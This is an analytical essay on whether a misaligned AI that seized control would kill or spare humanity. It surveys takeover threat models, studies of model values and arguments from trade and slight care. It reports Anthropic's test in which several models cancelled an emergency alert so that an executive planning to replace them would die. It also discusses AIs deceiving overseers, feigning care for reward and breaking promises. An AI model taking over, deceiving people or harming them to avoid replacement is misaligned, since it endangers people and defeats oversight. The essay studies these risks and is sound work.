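Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) divides the dangers that experts worry about into people using powerful AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) gives a more detailed classification, with five categories based on who intended to kill: a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, an AI, or nobody. These categories cover every possible case, and an event that fits more than one goes in whichever comes first on the list.

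They count the death of "all or almost all" people, so some of their cases would be mass death rather than extinction. They class an event as intentional even if the intention was to kill only part of the population. In their unintentional example, robots gain legal rights, take over most jobs and come to outnumber human voters. Covering farmland with solar panels then pays better than growing food, and most people starve. Nobody seizes power, so this might not be a takeover by Greenblatt's definition.

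Their example of killing by AI does involve a takeover. Two AI systems announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. A minority of people side with them, and a large part of humanity dies in the war that follows. The AIs then keep the survivors comfortable and entertained while secretly building an economy that runs without people. Once they have it, they use people and other living things as fuel and building material.

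These examples are fiction, written to answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone, and they don't show that any of it is likely. In the AI example, though, the AIs keep people under control for as long as they need to, and eventually kill them for their material, not because they fear a rival.

RAND published a more systematic study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread, and then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would want to and any catastrophe that left survivors.

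They reached a different conclusion about each of the three threats they studied:

- They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. It would be catastrophic, but some people would probably survive and could rebuild.
- They could not rule out extinction through engineered pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says that a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. The AI would therefore also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
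- They judged that deliberate heating of the climate could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, they called this a true extinction threat that might disprove their hypothesis, though they were unsure how AI would help bring it about.

The study also found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers. Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any were missing.

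An AI that had already taken over would control the physical systems and would have little need to deceive people who could no longer stop it. It might not need the objective of killing everyone either. RAND concluded that nobody could heat the climate that much by accident, partly because they would have to hide the work from human observers. After a takeover, the AI could do such work openly, and waste heat from its growing industry could make the Earth uninhabitable even if the AI never intended to kill anyone. Of RAND's four requirements, a takeover does least to remove the need to manage without human maintainers.

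The Existential Risk Observatory similarly objects to the study, arguing that taking control requires far fewer deaths than extinction does, and that an AI in control could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". It also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three threats that RAND considered. These are fair criticisms if the question is what could happen after a takeover. But the last survivors would still be hard to reach, and an AI that was killing people deliberately would need a reason to make the extra effort.

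Forecasters have raised the same difficulty. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reports on a tournament in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. They disagreed most about AI, and months of debate hardly brought them closer. Those who doubted that AI would cause extinction argued that the logistics would be extremely challenging, because millions of people live in very remote places and an AI would have little to gain from tracking them down.

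That is a good argument against a deliberate hunt for every last person, since remote communities are also the least able to build a rival. But those communities would still die if the air became unbreathable everywhere. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction this century can also have serious worries about it in the longer run. In the Forecasting Research Institute's later study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, sceptics about extinction from AI gave a median probability of 30% that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, compared with 40% among those who were more concerned. Severe harm included extinction, a major fall in population, or very low well-being.

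### Who would run the power stations?

At present, an AI that killed everyone would soon stop working. The AI Impacts post points out that people run the power grid and make the parts it needs, and that chips wear out. The supply chain for replacement chips is one of the most complicated in the world. A few companies in different countries carry out each stage, and much of what their engineers know comes from experience and has never been written down.

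In the comparison above, the weak AI could already manage without people, so its expected loss from killing them was only 4% of its goal. Suppose instead that it still depended on human engineers and, if it killed them, had a 60% chance of breaking down before it could replace them. Its expected loss from killing people would then be more than 60%, compared with 12% for containing them. It would have strong reason to keep alive at least the engineers and the people who fed and supplied them.

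An AI might try to learn the engineers' work first. AI Impacts replies that the AI would have to practise to be sure it could do everything, and that people would notice it running its own chip factories more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI might persuade or force the engineers to keep working, but it would need the cooperation of many people in different countries. One reader complains that the AI Impacts post never considers how the AI would try to solve these problems, and so misses obvious ways to reduce them.

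The forum post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* also argues that an AI could not kill everyone and survive until it had industry that could run without people. It warns that people would see ordinary robot factories going up and might attack them before they were finished. In one scenario, an AI secretly rules a country through human politicians. The post's rough guess is that building enough robots there might take about a year, with chip factories as the main obstacle. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, suggests that superintelligent AIs could create a robot economy within months. They could convert car factories to make robots, and in the meantime coach unskilled workers through construction jobs by phone.

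Scott Alexander answers that the AI could just wait. It would behave well, and companies and governments would give it more and more work because it was useful. Robots would replace factory workers and soldiers, and AIs would advise the people who still had jobs. Eventually robots would outnumber people and could run everything from the mines to the data centres. People would have built the AI's independent economy for it, so the AI would not have to hide the factories. After that, Alexander says, it could kill people however it wanted.

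He accepts that there might be many AIs by then, and that people might be able to bargain with some of them against the rest. Governments might also refuse to automate their armies, or might fit the robots with self-destruct switches. But he points out that people would have to keep control for as long as humanity lasts, because the AI would have to succeed only once.

Waiting makes it much more plausible that an AI could kill everyone, but weakens the argument that it would have to do so for its own safety. While the AI depends on people to run the mines and chip factories, it can't survive without them, even though they can do it serious harm. Once robots have taken over that work, the AI can survive without people, who by then can do it little harm. The threat of a rival is most likely to lead to extinction in the period between, when the AI no longer needs people but cannot yet contain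 them reliably. That period could be short if the AI's industry grew quickly, or long if several AIs were still fighting for control.

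## Would a misaligned AI care about people even slightly?

Christiano and Soares disagree about whether a misaligned AI would care even slightly about people surviving, which could be enough to save them. In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says he could see the chance that an AI would care a little being as low as 50%, but not 10%. Soares thinks making an AI care a tiny bit is "almost as hard as the entire alignment problem".

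Soares requires that the care last as the AI becomes vastly more capable, and that the AI still endorse it after thinking through its own values. A chatbot that is considerate today might meet neither condition.

### Where slight care might come from

Soares and Christiano debated this in 2023, in the comments on Soares's essay *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares argued that sympathy for every kind of mind is itself a human value, which an AI wouldn't acquire just by being intelligent. Christiano didn't dispute that, but he objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for their atoms.

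Christiano's evidence is humans, the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed. A trillionth of what humanity produces is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on the environment, on strangers they will never meet, and on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Christiano thinks humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to whatever weaker creatures were around. He therefore asks why anyone would be confident that an AI would give less than a trillionth, which would make it a million times less kind than people.

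One objection to reasoning from human kindness is that humans are a single, biased example. People who concluded that AIs would love art because humans do would be mistaking a human quirk for a general rule. Christiano replies that any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, so humans didn't pick the question just because they happen to do well on it.

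He also expects an AI's preferences to be messy. Suppose training leaves an AI with 1,000 separate preferences, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of including some concern for people. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one preference includes it is about 63%. But they wouldn't be fully independent, because the same data and training method would shape all the preferences. If either all of them included concern for people or none did, the probability would be only 0.1%. Messiness helps Christiano's case, but how much it helps depends on how strongly the preferences are correlated, which nobody has measured.

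According to Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky lists about ten accidents that made humans kind. For example, early humans had to trade favours, and they understood each other by imagining themselves in the other's place. Yudkowsky concludes that a different sort of mind is unlikely to go through the same accidents. Christiano concludes nearly the opposite. He argues that if ten separate things can each make a mind a little kinder, kindness can't be very strange, and an AI will probably have some influences of its own that make it kinder. Developers train AIs to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward them for at least appearing considerate.

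Soares answers that "kind" covers too many different things. In another essay, *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human niceness has many details, and that these would differ in a very dissimilar mind. Power corrupts humans, for instance, and a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way nobody knew to guard against.

In the 2023 exchange, Soares imagined an AI that sets aside a trillionth of its resources to grant people's wishes. In his scenario, only the most careful people use their wishes in a way that leaves them alive and well. An AI that wants to satisfy a baby's preferences has to decide whether the baby should grow up. Soares thinks a superintelligence could work out what people would want in such cases, but he doubts that it would be trying to do that rather than one of the many other things that could count as satisfying someone's preferences.

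Christiano thinks this makes the target look narrower than it is. If you are trying to help some creatures and they hate what you are doing, you try something else, and you don't need a complete moral philosophy to notice that they don't want to die. Soares is more worried about help that people accept at every step but that leads to an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

Christiano seems to have the stronger argument on whether everyone would die. Not wanting to be killed is one of the simplest and most widely shared human preferences, and an AI that gave any weight to what people want could hardly miss it. Soares's examples show how things might go badly for survivors. During the exchange, he moved a little towards the view that an AI with more or less random goals might keep existing humans alive and warp them in ways it preferred. He thought Christiano's argument might support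 at least a one-in-1,000 chance of that.

Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness before humans were very clever, and then had little time to remove it. Developers, however, keep training an AI as it gets smarter, so training could still remove habits that lower a very capable system's score. He thinks this would remove kindness only if kindness was a real disadvantage in training. That might happen often for an AI that spends years learning to win negotiations or military exercises, but rarely for one that learns to help patients.

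Competition between AIs could also eliminate slight care after training, if AIs that put everything into growth come to outnumber the rest. But an AI that gave up a billionth of its growth at each doubling would be only one part in 10 million smaller after a hundred doublings. It could also expand first and be kind later. Slight care would be less likely to survive if protecting people early on meant giving up a lot of growth, or if each generation of AIs copied its values imperfectly into the next.

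The kind of misalignment also matters. Developers try to make their systems care about people, but they might produce an AI with a distorted version of that concern. For example, it might put its users' approval above their welfare and still prefer them alive. Or they might produce an AI that has an unrelated goal and only pretends to care because pretending earns reward. Christiano's case is much stronger if the AI's concern is distorted, while Soares's is stronger if the AI is pretending, because its training would have taught it a lot about kindness without making it kind.

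### Why slight care need not earn a slight share

An AI could care about people and still give them nothing. Suppose it divides all its resources between making paper clips and supporting people. Let *P* be the share that goes to paper clips and *H* the share that goes to people, so that *P* + *H* = 1, and let *w* be the weight it puts on people. Here are two ways it might add up what it values:

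Linear: U = *P* + *wH*

Diminishing returns: U = ln *P* + *w* ln *H*

If the linear AI moves a thousandth of its resources from paper clips to people, U changes by (*w* − 1)/1,000. This is a loss if *w* is below 1, so the AI never makes the move. For the logarithmic AI, each extra unit of resources spent on either adds less to U than the one before. U is highest when a little more spent on either would add the same amount, which means 1/*P* = *w*/*H*, or *H* = *w*/(1 + *w*).

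| Weight on people (*w*) | Share the linear AI gives people | Share the AI with diminishing returns gives people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | Nothing | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in a billion | Nothing | 1 in a billion |
| 0.01 | Nothing | About 1% |
| 0.99 | Nothing | 49.7% |
| 1.01 | Everything | 50.2% |

A billionth of the Sun's output is more than twice the sunlight that reaches the Earth, so the AI with diminishing returns could leave the Earth its sunlight even if it gave people only that tiny weight. The linear AI could leave people with nothing even if it cared about them almost as much as it cared about paper clips.

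The logarithm makes this look too easy, though. As *H* approaches zero, ln *H* falls without limit, so an AI with this function would do almost anything to avoid leaving people with nothing. A less extreme possibility is an AI that always wants more paper clips but gains nothing from giving people more than they need to live on. We can predict what an AI will do by comparing the weight it gives people with what it would give up to spare them, but only if its values have roughly this shape.

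One critic of Greenblatt compares the linear case to shopping for fruit. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, not 1% apples, unless she also wants variety. The critic thinks AIs trained by reinforcement learning will usually choose this way.

Greenblatt replies that by slight care he means being willing to give up a billionth or a trillionth of what one has, however rich one is. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter wouldn't keep people. But humans often care about more than final arrangements. Even fairly utilitarian people, he says, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Many of them would object to the killing itself, whatever the gain.

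That reply seems right about people. Whether it is also right about an AI depends partly on what training rewards. An AI trained on a score for its results is less likely to develop an objection to killing than one that developers also penalise for how it gets those results. Companies use both kinds of training on the AIs they sell today.

### Horses, cows and replacements

Humans' treatment of animals is the closest thing to a historical record of how a powerful species treats weaker ones it cares about a little, and both sides of the debate can cite it.

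An AI that cares about people enough to prevent their extinction may still do little to prevent mass death. Affection helped some horses survive the arrival of the car, as Christiano would expect, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. The same proportional fall would leave fewer than a billion people alive.

Cows are harder to interpret because they are still useful. Soares says that people keep them partly because nobody can yet rearrange a cow's parts into something more useful than a cow. If laboratories learn to grow good beef cheaply, he thinks the cow population might collapse too. Christiano points out that people care a little about what the cows themselves want, and don't kill them for arbitrarily small gains. Both remarks fit the fact that people slaughter roughly 300 million cattle a year. Slight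 care does little to protect a cow from someone who wants beef, but it might protect people from an AI that has almost nothing to gain by killing them.

The wild ancestor of the cow, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627. By then farmers had filled Europe with its descendants, which generations of breeding had made smaller and tamer. People liked something about the aurochs, and they got more of it from an animal that suited them better.

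Soares expects an AI to do much the same. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he doesn't count it as sparing people if it builds an optimised imitation of them. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and also to end the suffering of wild animals, and who might end up with something not much like nature.

The 100 terawatts needed to feed and shelter everyone indoors come to 12.5 kilowatts per person, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. If an AI could run a humanlike mind on that little power, it could run about 600 of them with the energy needed to keep one person alive. An AI that wanted as many humanlike minds as possible could therefore be strongly tempted to use the energy for them instead of for living people.

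Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, took the argument further in the 2023 discussion. He thinks concepts like "kindness" and "existing agents" may stop making sense when a far more intelligent mind examines them. He compares this to someone long ago finding it strange that future humans would do nothing for the gods in the sky. Modern people do nothing for the gods because they stopped thinking of them as something that could have needs, not because they decided to be cruel. An AI might come to regard "what humans want" as a similar confusion, and be kind to some idealised version of humans instead. For a language model, Habryka speculates, that version might be a mind better than people at producing internet text.

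Christiano answers that people can care about individuals as well as types. Someone who merely liked the look of cows would happily swap them for better-looking ones, but someone who cares about a particular cow wants that cow to get what it wants. Similarly, parents don't usually replace a child with a cleverer one. Christiano doesn't believe that people who thought for long enough would give up 99% of their concern for creatures that already exist, and Greenblatt also finds this implausible.

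Habryka's analogy has a weakness, since people stopped caring about the gods after concluding that they didn't exist. An AI wouldn't make a similar discovery about people, and would find out more about their wishes as it learned more about them. But the aurochs example shows that replacement can happen without any deep change in concepts, as long as the care attaches to useful or pleasing features. Much of what developers train into AIs could be of this kind. An AI that likes satisfied users, for example, might prefer users who are easier to satisfy.

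### Care that people would not want

If sparing people would take almost none of an AI's resources, killing them would gain it almost nothing. Christiano points out that "even tiny preferences one way or the other" would then outweigh the resources at stake. A faint liking for people could lead the AI to spare them, but a faint dislike could lead it to kill them. An argument that an AI would spare people therefore has to show that its attitude to them would probably be favorable.

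There is some reason to expect a slight liking for people to be more common than a slight dislike, since developers reward AIs for treating people well and hardly anybody deliberately trains one to wish that humanity didn't exist. But a slight preference about something else could be just as bad for people. An AI might pick up a weak wish for less cancer, less crime or healthier wildlife, all of which would be easier to achieve on an Earth without humans. During training, acting on that wish would also have served people's welfare, so the AI would never have had to choose between the two.

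An AI that cares about people could also still harm them. Dog lovers bred the pug, and many pugs have trouble breathing. An AI might be fond of people but want them to be calmer or more grateful. Under Greenblatt's definitions, a person whom an AI drastically changes without consent counts as dead, so this kind of care could add to the death toll even if every human body stayed alive.

Even kind people usually respect the wishes of others only up to a point. If humans discovered a species whose adults planned to build a machine that would turn the whole species into paper clips, children included, many humans would want to stop them, by force if necessary. They would think of this as kindness, though the species would consider it a catastrophe. An AI that cared about people might feel much the same way about something people value, such as having children who will grow old and die.

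This casts more doubt on whether slight care would give people a tolerable future than on whether it would keep them alive, because an AI that wants to interfere with people needs them to exist. The attitudes that make extinction more likely are outright dislike of people and weak preferences that an empty Earth would satisfy best. Nobody has a good way to estimate how common these are compared with a weak wish for people to live.

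### What today's models choose

Researchers have started to measure how language models value human lives. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and made them pick one, answering only "A" or "B". They drew the outcomes from a list of 500, and asked each question with the options in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their method every outcome *x* has an average value μₓ and a spread σₓ, which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model picks *x* over *y* is

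P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the size of the gap into a probability. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* on average and both spreads are 0.5, the model picks *x* about 92% of the time.

The larger models gave surprisingly consistent answers. Fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular, with a model preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the preferences were ugly. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o appeared to value one Japanese life as much as about ten American ones, and its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More reassuringly, the larger models tended to be strongly averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power.

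Mazeika and colleagues found that a logarithm often fitted the models' answers very well, with *N* lives worth *a* ln *N* + *b*, so each additional life added less value than the one before. If such a curve held for all of humanity, an AI would mind a fall from 8 billion people to 80 million exactly as much as a fall from 100 people to one. Compared with keeping one person alive, keeping 8,000 alive would add about 40% as much value as keeping all 8 billion. An AI with these values would therefore have a strong reason to avoid extinction but a surprisingly weak one to avoid mass death. However, the curve comes from answers to short questions about much smaller numbers, and nobody knows whether it would hold for billions of people.

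Other researchers doubt that such answers reveal stable values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison between countries but let GPT-4o choose a neutral option. GPT-4o then consistently valued lives equally across nationalities. The wording of a question can also change the answer. In one disputed case, a smaller version of GPT-4o seemed to prefer receiving $30 to people's lives being saved, but after the question was changed, it chose the lives more than 99.9% of the time. *Frontier LLM Race/Sex Exchange Rates* reports an informal follow-up by the blogger Arctotherium, who used a similar method, and notes some of these criticisms.

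The same problem affects experiments on moral dilemmas. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl asked OpenAI's models about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeated the test on four models with four wordings for each scenario. The original prompt included the question "Should I pull the lever?", which can make a model cautious about giving advice, and named the dilemma, which can prompt a memorised answer. With those problems removed, all four models nearly always chose to save the larger number of people. That is a kind of concern for human life, but also a willingness to kill some people to save more.

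A model can have consistent preferences and still not act on them. If an AI's slight care for people appeared only in its answers to questionnaires, it would not lead the AI to spare anyone. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on questions about religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting. The paper then used the rankings in experiments on behaviour and, as its title indicates, found a gap between the models' preferences and their incentives to act. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models named their highest-utility option in just over 60% of open-ended questions.

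Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested behaviour more directly by putting 16 models from several companies in charge of email at fictional firms. In the most extreme scenario, an executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a server room where he would soon die. The AI could cancel the automatic alert to the emergency services, and most of the models did so at least some of the time. Anthropic stressed that the set-up was contrived. The scenario also gave the AI a strong motive to let the man die, since if he survived, the AI would be replaced and the goal it had been given would be set back. The test therefore resembles the case of the cow and the beef-eater, and is weak evidence of what the same models would do if saving him made almost no difference to them.

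There is less evidence on whether values last. Mazeika and colleagues asked models how they would feel about a future in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models disliked this more, especially when the preference was strong. If that tendency continues, an AI would try to keep its values, whether or not they included concern for people. But when the researchers trained a model further, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political preferences shifted, even in situations the training hadn't covered. Developers can therefore add concern for people fairly easily at present, and later training for some other purpose might remove it just as easily.

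These experiments all test large sacrifices, such as one life against ten. None tests whether a model would give up a billionth of everything it wanted so that people could live. The models also answer in seconds and have no power over their own training, whereas an AI that had taken over could examine its values for as long as it liked and rewrite the ones it found confused. Christiano expects a little care for people to survive that process, and Soares expects it to turn into something else. Experiments on current models can't show which of them is right, because they can only show the values an AI would start with.

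## Could trade or other powers give an AI a reason to spare people?

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if they had something to offer it, as a farmer keeps a cow for its milk, or if someone else offered it something in return for their survival. The offer could be tiny, since a patient AI with no rivals would lose very little by leaving people alive, but it would have to be worth more to the AI than using people's resources for something else.

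### Comparative advantage

Economists have known for two centuries that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. They call the reason comparative advantage. Suppose an AI that has taken over wants solar panels and cables, and a robot or a person can spend a day making one or the other:

| | Panels in a day | Cables in a day | Panels given up for each cable |
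|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The robot is far better at both jobs, but the person gives up fewer panels for each cable they make. Suppose the AI gives the person 2 panels for 10 cables. The person ends the day with twice as many panels as they could have made alone. The AI saves enough robot time to make 5 panels and gives away 2, so it is 3 panels better off.

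Salib and Goldstein (2026) use this reasoning in *AI Rights for Human Safety* to argue that people may have something to sell for much longer than many expect. Even when AIs are better than people at every task, their time may be so valuable that they would rather pay people to do the less important work.

But the calculation assumes that the person stays alive and keeps the food, land and power they live on. An AI in control could put those resources to other uses. Trading with the person gains it 3 panels a day, the output of 3% of a robot. On the figures given earlier, feeding and sheltering a person indoors would take about 12.5 kilowatts. If a robot ran on 10 kilowatts, the same power would run one and a quarter robots and make 125 panels a day. The person would still have a comparative advantage in cables, but the AI would gain about forty times as much by cutting off their power as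 by trading with them. Working horses were in this position once engines became cheap. They could still do some jobs, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares also expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Comparative advantage explains how two parties should divide work between them, but it gives the stronger party no reason to keep the weaker one if a robot could take its place.

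### Ants, servants and taxpayers

*We Don't Trade With Ants* (Grace, 2023) responds to the common argument that an AI wouldn't trade with humanity, just as humans don't trade with ants. Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because they can't tell them what a job is or what it pays. Ants could do plenty of jobs that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue to a crack inside a wall. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for perhaps $5, while human cleaners charge around $35 an hour. People can't force ants to do this work, because all they can do to ants by force is kill them.

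An AI could talk to people, so that obstacle would not apply. Grace also points out that even a creature with no skills can offer to move out of the way, which saves the trouble of killing it. For example, people and ants would both gain if the ants would leave a house in return for a plate of honey in the garden.

She concedes, though, that AI systems will probably eventually do everything people do, and that people would then be less useful to an AI than talking ants would be to people. Her argument is strongest for the period before that, when people still have what she calls niche uses. The offer to move out of the way could remain useful for longer, but people need somewhere to go. The offer would help if the AI wanted a particular valley for a factory, but not if its industry was overheating the whole planet.

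Stock thinks people are too useful for an AI to remove. He points out that they already spend their working lives building data centres and power stations, making chips and digging up rare earth metals, and believe it was their own idea. He calls them "the best servants anyone could dream of", and cheap ones. But in the same extract he imagines AI and people spending a century training robots to do everything people now do, after which people would no longer be cheap compared with robots. Even before then, an AI could keep only its servants and let billions of others die, since most people don't work in mines, power stations or chip factories.

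*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) works out what a superintelligence would do if it gave human welfare zero weight and wanted as much as it could get. Thompson begins with people who are strong enough to punish theft, then takes away their advantages one at a time. If they can't punish the AI but can flee to a rival AI, it has to limit what it takes or lose them. If they can't flee either, a patient AI still leaves them enough to go on producing, as a sensible dictator taxes his subjects but doesn't ruin them. If the AI has no long-term interest in people, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive unless it pays in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

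To check the dictator's reasoning, suppose people mine 100 tonnes of zinc a year. An AI that takes it all gets 100 tonnes once, because the miners then starve. If it takes 40 tonnes a year, it has more by the third year. But suppose its own robots could mine 1,000 tonnes a year from the same deposits if the miners and their towns were gone. It would then do better without the miners, and the more patient it was, the more it would gain by replacing them. Thompson's results therefore need a fourth condition, that people produce more of what the AI wants than it could produce with their resources. Human dictators have always met that condition, because they had no other way to get their fields ploughed.

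### Keeping people in case they prove useful

An AI with no present use for people might still keep them in case it found one later, since killing them can't be undone. Stock mentions that people could serve as insurance against an unforeseen crisis. For instance, if a fault disabled every machine at once, people might be able to restart them.

Sparing people would take so little that even a remote chance of their being useful might justify it. If the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance that living people will someday add a thousandth to what it can achieve, keeping them alive is worth a billionth of its goal, far more than it would lose from a month's delay. But in the earlier comparison, the danger of interference from well-guarded people was also about a billionth, which would cancel the benefit. All these numbers are invented, and a small change to any of them could reverse the result.

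The main objection is that an AI could keep its options open without sparing eight billion people. A few thousand would be enough to keep the species going, and the AI could hold them in a sealed, easily guarded habitat. A group that small couldn't show how a city of ten million works, and most of the world's languages would be lost. An AI that might one day want to study large societies would therefore have a reason to keep more people. For most other purposes, an AI that wanted to keep its options open would prevent human extinction but allow mass death.

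### Legal rights for AIs

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, want the law to give AIs and people more to gain from peace than from war. Under today's law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the company finds that the AI's goals differ from its own, it has good reason to switch the AI off or retrain it. That gives the AI a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to act first.

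They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. Here is a version with invented payoffs:

| | People keep the peace | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the peace | AI 3, people 3 | AI 0, people 5 |
| AI attacks | AI 5, people 0 | AI 1, people 1 |

If people don't attack, the AI gets 5 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If people do attack, it gets 1 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. People face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and each gets 1.

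Salib and Goldstein reject some simpler remedies. Threatening AIs with punishment does little, since they already expect people to switch them off. AIs would find it hard to trust a legal right not to be switched off, because people could withdraw it later. The two sides also can't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, the other would no longer exist to enforce it.

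They propose giving AIs the right to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. People might give an AI computing power to use as it liked, in return for a cure for a cancer. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce, and billions of them would add up to a large gain. Suppose this raised the value of peace to 10 for each side. An AI that expected people to keep the peace would then get 10 by keeping it too and only 5 by attacking. It would still attack if it expected people to attack, so in this version trade makes peace possible without guaranteeing it. AIs that owned property could also lose it, so fines and other penalties could begin to deter them.

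This argument is about preventing a takeover. Once an AI has effectively all the power, people can't effectively attack it, and no court can enforce a ruling against it. It could seize people's property at little risk, and the gains from trade would last only as long as people made things it couldn't make better itself. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word, and that an AI is unlikely to have a human sense of honour that would make it keep its word anyway.

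Law might survive a takeover by several AIs if they needed property rights to trade with each other. But they could respect each other's property and ignore people's. Settlers in North America enforced contracts among themselves while breaking treaties with the people whose land they were taking.

People might also try to bargain with a single AI while they still controlled it, agreeing to release it only if it promised to spare them. Soares thinks this would fail because people couldn't tell an AI that would keep the promise from one that was pretending. If they understood an AI's mind well enough to tell the difference, he says, they could probably build one that wanted to help them in the first place.

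### Selling people to aliens

Even if nobody on Earth could offer an AI anything in exchange for sparing people, somebody elsewhere might. The simplest proposal is that an AI expanding through space would eventually meet an alien civilisation, or an AI that aliens had built. Some aliens might want to rescue the species that the AI had displaced, and they might control galaxies of material that the AI could use to make paper clips. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to preserve something of humanity to trade for that material.

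Soares accepts that this could happen. He imagines the AI scanning people's brains before killing them, then selling the scans to aliens, who revive the people and give them a small region of space to live in. This is also the proposal's greatest weakness as a reason to leave anyone alive, because the AI could kill everyone and still collect the payment unless the aliens insisted on living bodies.

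The AI might also have to wait tens of millions of years to meet any aliens. Matolcsi (whose own proposal comes below) thinks the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light-years away, since otherwise they would have reached Earth already. If the AI valued each year just one part in a million less than the year before, a payment 50 million years away would be worth less than a billion-trillionth of the same payment today. Nobody knows whether the aliens would be kind, and some might pay for humans in order to do things to them that no human would want.

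### Bargains with civilisations one never meets

Acausal trade is a bargain between parties who never communicate and can't affect each other. For example, suppose two copies of the same program are in separate rooms, and each can either give up $1 so that the other receives $10, or do nothing. Since the copies run the same code on the same question, they will make the same choice. If both pay, each gains $9. A program that took this into account could decide to pay, even though its choice doesn't cause the other copy to do anything.

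The proposal for saving people extends this to different worlds. These could be branches of reality, if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, or very distant regions of a large enough universe. It goes like this:

1. In some worlds, people solve alignment and come to control billions of galaxies. In others, a misaligned AI takes over.
2. People in the successful worlds have more planets than they need, and some of them would gladly give up a few to save the people in the other worlds.
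3. They work out what the AIs in those worlds want, and which of them would spare people in return for it.
4. They make some of what those AIs want, such as paper clips, in their own world.
5. An AI in an unsuccessful world works out that they would do this. It cares about paper clips wherever they are, so it spares people, because AIs that spare people get more paper clips overall.

Soares argued against such hopes in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. He accepts that clever agents can cooperate without communicating, but he thinks people mistake this for general friendliness. An AI that wants paper clips will cooperate only if that gets it more paper clips, so the other side has to make its offer depend on what the AI does. If the AI would get the paper clips regardless, it will take them and kill people anyway.

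*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) quotes three more of Soares's objections and answers them. One is that successful worlds may be extremely rare. A 20% estimate of the chance of success may only reflect ignorance about an outcome that is already settled in almost every branch starting from the present. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, it happens in about one branch in 40 billion trillion, and the survivors would struggle to buy back even one star. Matolcsi replies that the bargain doesn't have to start from the present. Worlds that split from ours 200 years ago could contain similar people with much better luck, who could make the same offer.

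Soares also thinks the survivors might prefer to spend everything on their own world. Matolcsi finds this baffling, since many people would give up a few planets from their own share to save an Earth full of children.

The remaining objection is that the survivors wouldn't know what to pay. One AI might want paper clips and another giant gold obelisks, and the people the AIs killed left no record that could reach another world. I think the proposal is most likely to fail here, because the survivors would have to predict what a mind they had never observed would want and what it would choose, accurately enough for their payment to depend on its actual choice.

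### An AI that might be in a test

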